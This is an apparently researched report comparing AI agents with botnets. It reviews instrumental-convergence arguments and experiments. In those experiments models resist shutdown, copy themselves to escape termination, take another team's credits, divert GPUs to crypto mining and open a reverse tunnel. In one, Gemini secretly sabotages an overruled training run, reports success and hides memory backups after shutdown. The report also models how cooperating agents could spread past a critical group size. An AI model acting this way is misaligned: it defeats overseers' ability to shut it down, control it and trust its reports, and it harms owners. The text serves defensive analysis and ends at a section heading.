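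But unlike the bots in a simple peer-to-peer network, the machines in such a population are not equally important. In the example with 300 hosts, defenders who cleaned those machines would leave the other 9,700 without a model. The hosts would also be easier to spot than ordinary bots, because each would receive requests from dozens of other machines and run its graphics card hard. Defenders would have to act against most of them at about the same time, before the remaining agents could find other models.

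## Will agents seek money, computing power and survival?

An agent that loses its model or its host machine might look for a replacement, or it might stop. A bot has no such choice, because its operator decides what the botnet needs. Defenders could therefore predict much of a botnet's behaviour by assuming that its operator wanted to keep making money.

### What the profit motive predicted

Operators had a reason to hide their bots, since an owner who notices malware may remove it. Mirai disguised its process name. Similarly, a peer-to-peer program that the internet company Akamai analysed renames itself to resemble part of Linux. It then mines cryptocurrency, using the victim's processor for calculations that earn digital coins.

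Operators also had a reason to keep infected devices running, because a crashed camera or server couldn't send traffic or mine coins. And because someone had to be paid, investigators could look for payments like the one Daniel Kaye received from a Liberian internet provider.

How malware behaved depended on how its operator made money. CryptoLocker and WannaCry encrypted victims' files and displayed a ransom demand, because a demand works only if the victim notices it. When nobody profits from what an agent does, we can't use the profit motive to predict its behavior. The best-known alternative is instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals will seek many of the same means of achieving them.

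### The argument from instrumental convergence

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made an early version of the argument in 2008. He called the shared means "drives", tendencies that a system will act on unless something explicitly counteracts them. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to win chess games against good players. Even that goal gives it a reason to protect itself and gather resources. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument its usual form in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The argument has three premises when applied to agents.

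1. The agent has ends and plans ahead to achieve them.
2. Money, computing power and continued operation would help to achieve most ends in most situations.
3. An agent that plans ahead tends to pursue whatever helps it to achieve its ends.

Such agents will therefore tend to seek money, computing power and continued operation whatever their goals are, even if they don't fear death or enjoy wealth. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's version of the argument: "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead".

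*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) formalizes the idea by defining power as the ability to achieve a wide variety of goals. Its main theorem is roughly that the best way to achieve a randomly chosen goal usually passes through situations where the agent has more power.

A simplified example shows why. Suppose an agent must choose between two paths. One leads to shutdown, which is a single outcome, and the other leads to a choice of three outcomes. If we give all four outcomes random values, each is equally likely to be the best, so there is a 75% chance that the best one lies on the path that avoids shutdown. If that path led to 99 outcomes, the chance would be 99%.

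### Objections to the premises

The first premise may be false of some agents. A language model may have no lasting goals, and the evidence that current agents have goals nobody assigned is weak. But an assigned task is also a goal, so the worry still applies to an agent that is only carrying out its task.

The second premise is harder to defend than it looks, because an agent can have several goals. Thorstad (2026) points out in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that survival may help with one goal and conflict with another, such as respecting what people want. We can't tell what the agent will do without knowing its other goals and how heavily it weighs them. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* adds that the argument needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, and finds that the existing accounts don't support the frightening conclusion.

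Resources also help much less with a short task than with a long one. Suppose an agent's server has a 1% chance of failing in any week. The agent could rent a second server that would take over smoothly, but there is a 5% chance that the owner would see the bill and stop the agent. If the task takes an hour, the first server has only about a 0.006% chance of failing, so renting a second would cut the chance of success from almost 100% to 95%. If the task is to keep a website running for a year, the chance of success is 0.99⁵², or about 59%, with one server, and renting a second would raise it to 95%.

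So whether an agent has a reason to acquire anything could depend on its job. Most errands give it no reason, but a job with no natural end, such as looking after an inbox, could give it a strong one. OpenClaw runs all day, and an owner can give it that kind of job.

Critics of the third premise accept that agents have some tendency to seek these things but doubt that it is strong. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, imagines an agent, Sia, whose desires are chosen at random, and works out what ordinary decision theory implies about its choices. Sia is somewhat biased towards plans that keep more options open, because there are more such plans. But Sia is also biased towards plans that leave less to chance, and keeping options open usually leaves more to chance. Gallow has "no idea" which bias will be stronger in a particular decision.

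Gallow also finds a bias towards preserving one's present desires, as Bostrom suggested. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. Whether an agent tries to preserve its goals matters to an owner who wants to give it a new task without having to remove it.

Thorstad discusses a theorem by Elliott Thornley about shutdown. Under six assumptions, an agent will try to stop people from pressing its shutdown button if it expects to do better by its own preferences by running, and will press the button itself if it expects to do worse. Thorstad replies with the example of a dog that would rather eat something disgusting it has picked up, but drops it when asked. An agent might similarly prefer to keep running unless somebody asks it to stop, though developers would have to train that preference successfully.

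The argument's defenders have also qualified it. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that an agent has an incentive to persist whatever its goals, but concedes that unless we know how large the incentive is, we have "an incentive, not a prediction". Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne take the argument seriously but note that an AI might want power only weakly, just as a state can seek power without wanting to destroy every rival.

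Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, concludes that neither the informal arguments nor the theorems establish a version of instrumental convergence strong enough to support fears of catastrophe. A defender only needs to know whether to expect an agent to rent a server or disable an off switch. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the argument that agents will seek power but thinks it may predict little, because we often can't say which of two options gives an agent more power until we know its goals. The argument predicts more about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power. An assistant on an old laptop is not in that position, so experiments are a better guide to its behaviour than the theory.

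### Tests of shutdown resistance

The best-known experiments come from Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, the group that also studied self-copying models. According to Thorstad, they gave thirteen models maths problems to fetch one at a time by running a command. Partway through, the models received a message warning that running the command again would start a script to shut them down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered further problems.

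OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88–95% of runs. Telling the models to comply with shutdown requests reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs when the prompt explained that it should comply even if it couldn't finish the task, and in 2% when the prompt put shutdown above "literally any other instruction".

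Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* tested whether the models were trying to survive or just to finish the maths. Researchers ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times on each of five versions of a similar test.

| What the model knew | Runs in which it complied at once |
|---|---|
| It had to finish the problems, and a shutdown message then appeared | 7% |
| It also knew in advance that such a message might appear and that it must comply | 84% |
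| Allowing the shutdown took priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model would replace it after a complete wipe | 100% |
| The shutdown request came only after it had submitted its answers | 100% |

The 7% figure overstates how often the model resisted shutdown, because DeepMind counted anything except immediately running the command as a failure to comply, including attempts to save work or hand in answers early. Palisade counted only successful sabotage. In a third of the non-compliant runs in the first version, Gemini also raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the real puzzle.

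The last two rows are the most informative because, if the model had wanted to survive for its own sake, the threat of replacement should have made it resist, and finishing the maths should have made no difference. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time, both with the clearer instructions and after finishing their work. DeepMind did not test Grok 4, so these results don't explain why that model went on resisting. DeepMind says its results leave room for a mild preference for self-preservation.

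Commenters on the post disagreed about what the results meant for instrumental convergence. One thought the models had reasoned as the theory predicts, since they saw that shutdown would stop them from finishing their task. This commenter thought explicit instructions could override that reasoning, but nobody could list every harmful means that an agent might find useful. Another thought the tests showed only a narrow tendency to avoid shutdown during a particular task, not a general tendency to stay running.

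The narrow tendency would still be a nuisance to an owner who tried to switch off an agent halfway through a job. It would be worse in a job that never ends, because the agent would never reach the point where DeepMind's models complied. But it is easier to manage than a survival drive. An owner can say in advance that stopping takes priority, though the results for Grok 4 show why the off switch should also work without the agent's cooperation. This applies to physical machines too, since *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) reports that Palisade observed some resistance when it tested a robot in December 2025.

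### Tests based on ordinary office work

Dramatic threats of shutdown may themselves affect how models behave. Other experiments have similar problems, including University of California tests in which models acted to preserve other models, as reported by Fortune (2026). Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) used more ordinary situations in *Instrumental Choices*, giving agents seven office jobs, such as covering a shortfall in a cloud-computing budget, saving a training run that was about to end and finishing an analysis before a virtual machine closed. Each job had an official procedure and a tempting shortcut, such as taking another team's credits or disabling the shutdown controls.

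The researchers tested ten models on every job under eight sets of conditions, three times each, for 1,680 runs in all. Agents took a shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took one.

| Change in the conditions | Change in the rate of shortcuts |
|---|---|
| The official procedure no longer works | +15.7 percentage points |
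| The rules permit the shortcut | +6.2 |
| The rules about the shortcut are vague | +4.8 |
| The prompt calls success critical | 0.0 |
| The prompt adds an existential threat to the critical stakes | −0.5 |
| The shortcut remains permitted but no longer helps | −7.6 |

The first row reflects a rise from 4 shortcuts in 210 runs to 37. Faced with the same 500-credit budget shortfall, the model GLM-5.1 took the credits from another team, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the job unfinished. The last row suggests that agents took shortcuts partly because the shortcuts were useful, as the convergence argument predicts. Mentioning high stakes made almost no difference.

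Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues reviewed the 86 shortcuts and judged that 83 served the assigned job. In 74 of those, the agent had tried the official procedure first. The reviewers found no direct evidence of coherent long-term planning against users. A small follow-up with the Gemini models suggested that agents take fewer shortcuts when they have an approved way to report problems. When the official procedure didn't work, the models took a shortcut in 13 of 18 runs without this option and in 4 of 18 with it. Reminding them of the rules worked equally well.

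A 5.1% rate is low for a single job, but the shortcuts could add up for an agent that does hundreds. But the rate depends heavily on which jobs the researchers chose, since three of the seven accounted for 73 of the 86 shortcuts. The tests also had short tasks and no real users, so they don't show how often agents at home would take such shortcuts.

### Copying under threat of termination

An agent that expects to lose its machine could try to move to another one. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, tested this at the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Their agents ran as a service on Kubernetes, software that manages programs across a group of computers. An automated process kept reducing the number of copies of the agent that Kubernetes was set to run.

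Adding copies to the old deployment helped only briefly, because the process removed them again. To succeed, the agent had to create a separate deployment that the process would not touch. The researchers tested 21 model variants, including these eight.

| Model | Launched at least one copy | Escaped to a new deployment | Went beyond three copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 70% | 70% | 70% |
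| DeepSeek-V3 | 90% | 50% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 40% | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 20% | 80% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | 20% | 60% |
| o4-mini | 100% | 0% | 30% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 100% | 0% | 70% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 80% | 0% | 0% |

Many models kept adding copies to the deployment that was shrinking. Others escaped but didn't realise it. In one run, for example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet created a working deployment, saw that the old one was still losing copies, and created another. Every percentage is a multiple of ten, which suggests about ten runs per model, so small differences between models mean little. These models are old, and newer ones would probably make fewer such mistakes.

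Liu and colleagues told each agent in its prompt that its "primary mission" was to keep its service continuously available. They also warned that the number of copies might fall and told the agent to respond. They describe the agents as responding to "existential threats", but staying online was the assigned task, so the experiment can't show whether an agent would seek to survive without being asked. The agents also didn't have to break into anything, because they already had permission to create deployments with a single command.

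The experiment does show how an owner could accidentally create a self-copying agent. "Keep this service running whatever happens" sounds like a reasonable instruction, and many of these models responded to a similar one by launching more copies than necessary.

### Mining with and without an order

Alibaba has reported a case of an agent acquiring resources without being asked. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes training ROME, a model for agent work, by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behavior earned a reward. Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach the internal network and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining.

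The team first suspected a configuration error or an intruder, but the violations recurred across training runs. The team then compared the firewall's timestamps with the training records and found that the suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. According to the logs, the agent had started the steps that led to the traffic. In one case it opened a reverse tunnel, a connection from inside the network that an outside computer can use to get in. It also diverted graphics processors from training to mining cryptocurrency.

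According to *Let It Flow*, the task prompts did not request any of this, and the tasks did not require it. That makes ROME better evidence of unprompted resource acquisition than the Shanghai experiment. But it isn't clear that the agent was seeking money. Mined coins help an agent only if it controls the account that receives them and can spend them later, and the report of the incident identifies neither an account nor a plan for the money. The team calls the behaviour an "instrumental side effect", which leaves open whether the mining served any purpose.

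There are simpler explanations. The agent may have tried many commands during training and repeated ones it had seen in public code. Some of its training tasks came from public software projects and developer forums, so a task might have contained a hidden mining program that the agent ran without understanding it. The logs make an outside intruder unlikely, but choosing between the other explanations would require seeing the agent's reasoning and the code it ran. ROME shows that an agent can divert computing power without being told to, but its motive is not yet known.

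The motive is much clearer for the agent whose instructions Symantec's decoy captured, because its operators ordered the mining. Markovic says they called this directive "Skynet" mode. Another part of the instructions described the model as a fictional companion devoted to the operator, and any refusal as betrayal.

The operators of this agent chose its aim and left only the steps to the model, though Poireault calls the agent "self-directed". In that respect it resembles an ordinary botnet with a more flexible planner. The cloud-security company Sysdig saw a similar arrangement in June 2026, when an attacker used exposed models to direct an automated hacking tool. A cryptocurrency miner on a hacked machine is therefore still good evidence that a person wants money, even when an agent installed it.

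### Following the money, and expecting quiet

Investigators can still trace the money when criminals deploy or hijack agents for profit. Cryptocurrency mining pays into someone's account, although the Symantec agent's operators chose Monero, a currency that hides who pays whom. Criminals also sell access to hijacked models, according to SecurityWeek's *LLMs Hijacked, Monetized in ‘Operation Bizarre Bazaar’*, and a seller has to advertise and collect payment. Attackers who pay for a hosted model leave a paper trail, as Fishbein explains in *How attackers are gaining access to LLM inference*, which is one reason they prefer to steal access.

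Tracing money is less useful when an agent causes harm while doing a task for its owner, because there may be no proceeds. Andrew's agent got him a better place on a gym's waitlist, and nobody paid for it. A self-directed agent that sought money would presumably spend it on servers or model access. Tracing those payments could show defenders which rental company or model provider to ask to cut the agent off, though it wouldn't lead to a culprit.

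Whether an agent will hide its activity is harder to predict. Operators can still order it to, and the mining script sent to Symantec's decoy would have hidden the miner and erased logs. An agent that is only trying to finish a job may not hide what it does. ROME set off alarms, and GLM-5.1 stated in its final report that it had taken another team's credits. But other agents in the same study gave false accounts, such as a Gemini model that described an unauthorised transfer as "finance-approved". Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues caution that such statements don't prove deliberate deception. Whatever the cause, defenders should check an agent's actions against system records and not rely on its own report.

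Training can also make agents harder to notice. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* warns that if developers penalise power-seeking only when they see it, they may reward agents that seek power discreetly. An agent that attracts no attention may therefore still be harmful, and conspicuous activity doesn't necessarily mean that a careless criminal is controlling the agent.

### Restraint toward the host

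Restraint toward the host is the least reliable of the three expectations. A mining operator loses income if the host fails, but an agent with a short task has no reason to keep the machine working afterwards. An agent that needs its host to keep running would have a reason to protect it, but not the owner's files, budget or other devices. Even then, the agent would have to understand its situation to act on that reason, and the agents in the Shanghai experiment often didn't. Gemini 2.5 Flash launched the most surplus copies of any model tested but seldom escaped.

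Botnet operators had to learn how much load a victim's machine could bear, because their income depended on it. An agent's owner has to set that limit by capping the agent's spending, processor time and number of copies in a way the agent can't change.

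## Does a population of agents grow as a botnet does?

The harm agents could do also depends on how many there are and whether that number is growing. Since the 1990s, researchers have had a simple account of how worms spread. It fits agents that work alone, but may not fit agents that help one another.

### How a worm population grows

In July 2001 a worm called Code Red infected Microsoft web servers. Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, modelled its spread with one main number, K, which is how many new victims each infected server finds per hour at the start. If a is the share of vulnerable servers already infected, then

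growth of a per hour = K × a × (1 − a)

While the fraction of vulnerable servers that are infected is small, the number of infected servers grows exponentially. As that fraction approaches 1, the worm mostly finds servers it already controls, and growth stops.

K depends on the worm's code and on how common vulnerable machines are, not on how many machines are already infected. Early in an outbreak, the number of infected servers therefore grows at the same percentage rate whether it is 10 or 10,000. Staniford and colleagues found that a K of 1.8 fitted the July outbreak well.

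This model leaves out losses. White, Kephart and Chess (1995), in *Computer Viruses*, had already included them in their work at IBM. They gave each virus a birth rate, at which an infected computer infects others, and a death rate, at which people find and remove infections. In a simulation of 100 computers, a virus with a birth rate 10% below its death rate infected a few machines and died out. One with a birth rate five times its death rate spread until the number of infected machines levelled off. *Thresholds for virus spread on networks* gives a similar condition, that an outbreak can become large only if R₀, the average number of new infections each infection causes, is above 1.

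Real botnets also gain and lose machines constantly. Herwig, Harvey and colleagues found in *Measurement and Analysis of Hajime, a Peer-to-peer IoT Botnet* that half of Hajime's bots lasted no more than about five hours, which suggests that devices often restarted and were reinfected. The number of active bots doubled almost immediately when Hajime began exploiting a new flaw in March 2018. Mirai held 200,000–300,000 devices in September 2016, according to Antonakakis and colleagues. It peaked in late November, after a variant began exploiting a flaw in home routers, and fell to about 100,000 devices by the end of February, probably in part because some internet providers acted against it.

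New code and new defences changed these rates, but the size of the botnet did not make each bot better at breaking in. A bot in a network of 600,000 tried passwords from a fixed list, just as the first hundred bots had.

### Agents that work alone

*Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) adapts this kind of model to AI agents that try to increase their numbers. New agents can come from stolen API keys, hacked machines or existing agents that join, as agents did in the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident. The model uses six quantities.

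- N is the number of active agents. An agent counts only if it can help to add more, and a controller counts as one agent together with its subagents.
- τ (tau) is the average time that an attempt to add agents takes, called a round here.
- q is the probability that an attempt by one agent working alone succeeds.
- p(N) is the probability that a joint attempt by N agents succeeds.
- κ (kappa) is the average number of agents that a success adds for each agent taking part.
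- μ (mu) is the share of existing agents lost in each round, for example because their computing budget runs out or defenders shut them down.

If the agents work alone, they make N attempts per round. On average qN of these succeed and add κqN agents, while μN agents disappear:

change in N per round = κqN − μN = N(κq − μ)

The population grows if κq > μ, or equivalently if q > μ/κ. N multiplies both gains and losses, so it doesn't affect whether the population grows. Agents that work alone are like bots in this respect.

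### Agents that work together

Now suppose that all N agents make one joint attempt per round, and that success adds κ agents for each member of the group:

change in N per round = N(κp(N) − μ)

The required success rate is still μ/κ, but if larger groups succeed more often, a group can reach that rate by being large enough, even if its individual agents are no more capable.

To estimate how p rises with N, Crawley and Tanaka treat a break-in as a search through a branching tree of possible steps. They assume that searching a little deeper always solves the same fraction of the remaining failures, that the work grows exponentially with depth, and that agents can divide the branches among themselves and share what they find. Together these assumptions give

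p(N) = 1 − (1 − p(1)) × N^(−β)

Here β (beta) measures the gain from cooperation. Doubling the group multiplies its probability of failure by 2^(−β). If β is 0.05, each doubling removes only about 3.4% of the remaining failures.

Setting p(N) equal to μ/κ gives the critical population size:

N_crit = [(1 − p(1)) ÷ (1 − μ/κ)]^(1/β)

Groups below a threshold size shrink on average, and larger ones grow. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect, after Warder Allee, who found with a colleague in 1932 that goldfish survived longer in a group than alone.

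### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for real agents. If κ is 0.5 and μ is 0.1, the required success rate is 0.1 ÷ 0.5 = 0.2.

Agents that work alone with a success rate of 0.1 die out. Each round adds 5% to the population and removes 10%, so it halves in about 14 rounds, whether it began with ten agents or ten thousand.

If cooperation gives p(N) = 1 − 0.9 × N^(−0.05), the critical size is (0.9 ÷ 0.8)^20, or about 10.5.

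| Agents working together | Chance that the joint attempt succeeds | Average change per round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | −5.0% |
| 5 | 17.0% | −1.5% |
| 10 | 19.8% | −0.1% |
| 11 | 20.2% | +0.1% |
| 100 | 28.5% | +4.3% |
| 1,000 | 36.3% | +8.1% |

The eleventh agent makes almost no difference to the group's ability, but it turns a very slow average decline into very slow average growth.

A group's actual growth can differ widely from these averages, because a joint attempt succeeds or fails for everyone at once. In the example, a success multiplies the group by 1.4 and a failure multiplies it by 0.9. A group that succeeds exactly once in five rounds shrinks to 1.4 × 0.9⁴, or 92% of its original size, even though a success rate of 0.2 keeps the average size steady. The average stays level only because a few lucky groups grow a great deal. For a typical group to grow, the success rate must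 be about 24%, which takes about 28 agents. The threshold is therefore less sharp than the formula suggests.

### Losses, resources and the mix of agents

Crawley and Tanaka assume that the share of agents lost each round doesn't depend on the size of the group. This seems to favor the agents, because a larger group makes more connections and has to exchange more messages, which could make it easier to detect. The worm Conficker, studied in *Hybrid Epidemics* (2014), deliberately sent only eight probes a minute, which helped it avoid detection.

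Suppose that every 100 agents in the example add 2 percentage points to the 10% loss rate. The group would then grow only between 12 and about 310 agents. If every 100 agents added 10 points, no group would grow. Crawley and Tanaka suggest extending the model so that losses vary with group size, but nobody knows how quickly detection would rise in practice as the group grew.

The model also assumes that agents never run short of machines, keys or other agents to recruit, so a group above the threshold grows forever. The Code Red worm had nearly run out of vulnerable servers within a day, and agents would also be limited by the number of machines that can run a model. Such shortages would limit the size of a large population, but they wouldn't necessarily stop a small one from crossing the threshold.

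A less obvious assumption is that a success adds more agents when the group is larger. This makes sense if the group finds a flaw in widely used software, since every member can then use it to capture machines. It makes less sense if the group breaks into one server with room for only a few copies. If each success in the example added five agents, however many took part, a single agent would gain 0.5 agents per round on average and lose 0.1. The population would then grow from the start, with no threshold, and level off at about ten. Whether agents have a critical population size therefore depends on what they break into as well as how well they cooperate.

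Finally, the model keeps the mix of agents fixed. A real population might start on good hardware and spread to machines that can run only weaker models, which would lower its average ability as it grew. The added variety could help, though. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) found that adding agents brings diminishing returns in every kind of team, but mixed teams keep improving for longer because their members duplicate less of one another's work.

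### Do larger teams of agents perform better?

The largest relevant test is in *Agensh* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, Microsoft Research, 2026), which gave teams of agents six hours to rebuild existing programs from scratch without internet access. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and had no central coordinator. They chose their own work, sent messages and kept shared notes. A team's score was the share of tests that its rebuilt program passed.

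| Agents | Average score on the five hardest programs | Score on pandoc, a document converter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.31% | 33.89% |
| 8 | 20.68% | – |
| 32 | 26.52% | – |
| 128 | 28.78% | 50.94% |
| 1,024 | – | 55.06% |

If we treat these scores as success probabilities, the results from the smallest and largest teams imply a β of about 0.03 for the five programs and 0.06 for pandoc, so the 0.05 in the worked example is a reasonable size for a gain from cooperation. But passing more tests is different from succeeding at a break-in, where a partly finished attack may achieve nothing. The larger teams also had many more agents working for the same six hours, so the scores don't separate the benefit of cooperation from the benefit of extra computing. This matters less for Crawley and Tanaka's model, in which each new agent brings its own computing.

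There is less evidence on hacking. Crawley and Tanaka fitted their formula to OpenAI's results for teams of 1, 4 and 16 agents on SEC-Bench Pro, which tests whether agents can write a working exploit for a known flaw. β ranged from 0.025 to 0.069, depending on how much reasoning OpenAI allowed. Each estimate rests on only three team sizes, and Crawley and Tanaka warn against extending the curves to larger groups. In the worked example, the threshold would be about 111 agents with a β of 0.025, and between 5 and 6 with a β of 0.069. There is far too little data to estimate where a real threshold would be.

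Other studies found that agents can perform worse when they cooperate. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with teams that had the same total computing budget. The teams' results ranged from 80.8% better on a financial task that agents could divide up to 70% worse on a planning task whose steps depended on one another. Teams also tended to do worse when a single agent already succeeded more than 45% of the time. Li (2026), in *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, also attributes declines in larger teams to the cost of coordination. Spreading involves both kinds of work, because many agents can search for vulnerable machines at once, but breaking into one usually takes a sequence of dependent steps.

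Gains may also stop at some team size. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) measures how many members of a team contribute independent evidence, and describes cases in which the gains from adding agents have a hard limit. Crawley and Tanaka examine how such limits would affect their threshold. In their example, a group of 16 agents succeeds 10% of the time, the required rate is 20% and β is 0.035.

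| How the group's useful work changes with its size | Sizes at which the population grows |
|---|---|
| In proportion to the number of agents | Above about 463 |
| More slowly than the number of agents (as N^0.72) | Above about 1,714 |
| Levels off, on a scale of 1,500 agents | Above about 550 |
| Peaks at 1,500 agents, then falls | Between about 761 and 2,610 |

The threshold remains in all four cases, though its value changes a great deal. With a slightly lower β, it would disappear in the last two, because no group would ever be good enough at breaking in to replace its losses. Existing measurements make it plausible that larger groups of agents are better at breaking in, but they don't show that any group could sustain itself.

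### A small outbreak as a sample of a large one

Worm researchers have often studied small networks to learn how worms behave in large ones. Weaver, Hamadeh and colleagues (2004), in *Preliminary results using scale-down to explore worm dynamics*, approximated worldwide outbreaks by shrinking the network. *Towards Early Warning Against Internet Worms Based on Critical-Sized Networks* looks for the smallest network that defenders can monitor and still correctly project a worm's behaviour in much larger ones. Both approaches are reasonable for a worm whose copies work independently, because each copy is about as capable in a small outbreak as in a large one.

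When agents cooperate, a small outbreak could fade away and give false reassurance about a larger one. In Crawley and Tanaka's example, a laboratory that tested up to 16 agents would see the population shrink every time, although a population of 500 of the same agents would grow. The self-copying experiments described earlier each began with a single agent, so a failure to spread in one of them would show little about a group of a thousand.

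Crawley and Tanaka point out that OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematics problem, but has published results on hacking-related tasks only for teams of up to 16 agents. They propose that developers test gradually larger groups in controlled environments, measure how success changes with size, and keep deployments below the estimated threshold. They also want the threshold re-estimated for each generation of models, because more capable agents need fewer partners.

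This advice is sensible even if the model is wrong in its details, because the tests would show whether success rises with group size at all. But a threshold estimated in a laboratory would carry over poorly to the internet, because it depends on μ and κ, and both depend on how well other people defend their machines.

### When a partial clean-up is enough

Removing most of an ordinary worm's infections delays its spread. Code Red switched itself off on the night of 19 July 2001, but it survived on servers with wrong clocks and spread again on 1 August. Staniford and colleagues estimated its new growth rate, K, at about 0.7, which suggests that owners had fixed slightly more than half of the vulnerable servers. The second outbreak was slower, but it still grew from the few infections that remained.

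Something similar happened in March 1992, when news reports about a virus called Michelangelo led huge numbers of people to check their computers. They found many other viruses too, and reports of infections dropped for a few months. White and colleagues say the effect was temporary because the clean-up removed infections without changing how easily viruses spread.

In the cooperative model, a large enough clean-up can cause the population to collapse even if some agents survive it. With the numbers from the worked example, if defenders remove 98% of 1,000 agents, the remaining 20 grow by about 1.3% per round and the population recovers. If defenders remove 99.5%, the remaining five shrink by 1.5% per round, then faster as the group gets smaller, until it collapses. Five surviving bots, by contrast, would multiply at the same percentage rate as the original 1,000.

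Defenders can also raise the critical size by removing agents faster from then on. If the loss rate in the example rises from 10% to 15% per round, the critical size goes from about 11 agents to about 152. A clean-up that removed 90% of the 1,000 agents would then leave 100, which is too few for the group to grow. If the loss rate reached 50%, equal to κ, no group could grow even if every attempt succeeded.

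Cutting the agents' communications could also work, because the threshold applies to each cooperating group, not to the total number of agents. In the example, a group of forty agents grows by 2.6% per round. If defenders split it into eight groups of five that can't reach one another, every group shrinks. Splitting a botnet this way hinders its operator, but each bot can still infect machines as well as before.

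Defenders would rarely know where the threshold was or how many agents remained, so they shouldn't stop a clean-up early in the hope that the rest will die out. The model also assumes that a group's ability depends only on its present size, but a few survivors could keep passwords and attack methods that a much larger group had found. The one agent that Guan and colleagues missed did this. Defenders removing cooperating agents would therefore have to change stolen passwords, fix the flaws the group had found and take away its shared notes.

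## What changes when the agent can talk to its owner?

Defenders who clean up a botnet usually need help from the owners of the infected machines, because they can't reset devices in other people's homes. These owners gain nothing from the bot and rarely know it is there, so defenders can expect them to want it removed once they learn of it. An agent's owner, by contrast, installed the agent, may rely on it, and may first hear of a problem from the agent itself.

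### How warnings worked against Mirai

*Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* (Çetin, Gañán and colleagues, 2019) measured what happens when an internet provider warns the owners of infected devices. The study followed 220 customers of a European provider whose home networks contained a Mirai infection. The provider put some of them in a "walled garden", a quarantine that let them open only 41 approved websites. If they tried to visit any other site, they saw a page about the infection and how to remove it. Others got the same advice only by email, and a control group got no warning.

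In the walled garden, 92% of the infections disappeared within 14 days. Email made no observable difference. In the control group and two other networks where nobody sent warnings, 58–74% of infections disappeared anyway, probably because Mirai doesn't survive a restart.

The owners didn't have to understand the problem. Many tried to remove malware from a camera by running antivirus software on a computer. In *User compliance and remediation success after IoT malware notifications*, Rodríguez, Verstegen and colleagues (2021) surveyed 95 customers from a similar experiment. Of those who had received a warning, 92% reported taking at least one of five recommended steps, such as restarting the device or changing its password, but only 24% reported taking all five.

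A walled garden would at first work well against an agent that uses a hosted model, because the agent couldn't reach the model unless the model provider was on the approved list. But quarantined customers could release themselves by filling in a form about what they had fixed, and Rodríguez and colleagues note that even an empty form worked. An owner who wanted the agent back could submit the form without fixing anything. The internet provider withdrew this option from customers who kept returning to quarantine, and that restriction would matter more with agents than it did with cameras.

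Defenders couldn't count on restarts to stop the agent, since owners who want an assistant will start it again. Emailing the owner a warning could do more harm than good, because an agent that manages the inbox may read the warning first, and the owner may see only the agent's summary.

How owners respond will also depend on what the agent has done. The owner of a hijacked agent has good reason to help defenders, but will want the agent repaired, not just removed. The owner of an agent that harms strangers while doing its job, as Andrew's did at the gym, has less reason to help.

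### Leaving facts out of a report

An agent could influence its owner by leaving facts out of its reports, arguing to stay in use, benefiting from the owner's attachment, or making threats. Leaving facts out takes the least skill, because owners don't act on problems they haven't heard about.

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) searched for this kind of behaviour in simulated workplaces, with another AI playing the people. In one simulation, Gemini 3.1 Pro was the main research agent on a project to remove certain internal representations from a model during training. It had objected to the plan, and the project's leader had overruled it. Before the training run began, Gemini planted a file of zeros that the software loaded in place of the approved one. The run finished normally but removed nothing. Gemini reported that the run had succeeded and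 did not mention swapping the file.

Gemini interfered secretly in 11 of 20 runs, and in another eight it interfered but told the team. Among the 11 other models, only Kimi K2.6 did anything secretly, in one run of 20. These rates don't show how often agents hide things in ordinary use, because Lynch and colleagues were looking for failures and had adjusted the scenario partly by testing it on Gemini. In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini raised the possibility that it was being evaluated.

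In that simulation, Gemini was protecting another model from a change it objected to, not trying to keep itself running. In a second simulation, closer to an owner's situation, Gemini ran as an OpenClaw agent with instructions to comply gracefully if its operator shut it down. When the operator told it to finish its work and write a final post, it copied its memory files to a public website and asked readers to make copies. The operator then told it to remove the backup, and Gemini took down the public request but secretly saved another copy elsewhere.

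Lynch and colleagues give no rate for this behaviour, so their result shows only that a current model can do it. But an owner who checked the public page would have thought the matter was settled. Shutdown-resistance tests that count only open refusals would miss an agent that agrees to stop and leaves a copy behind.

### Arguing to stay in use

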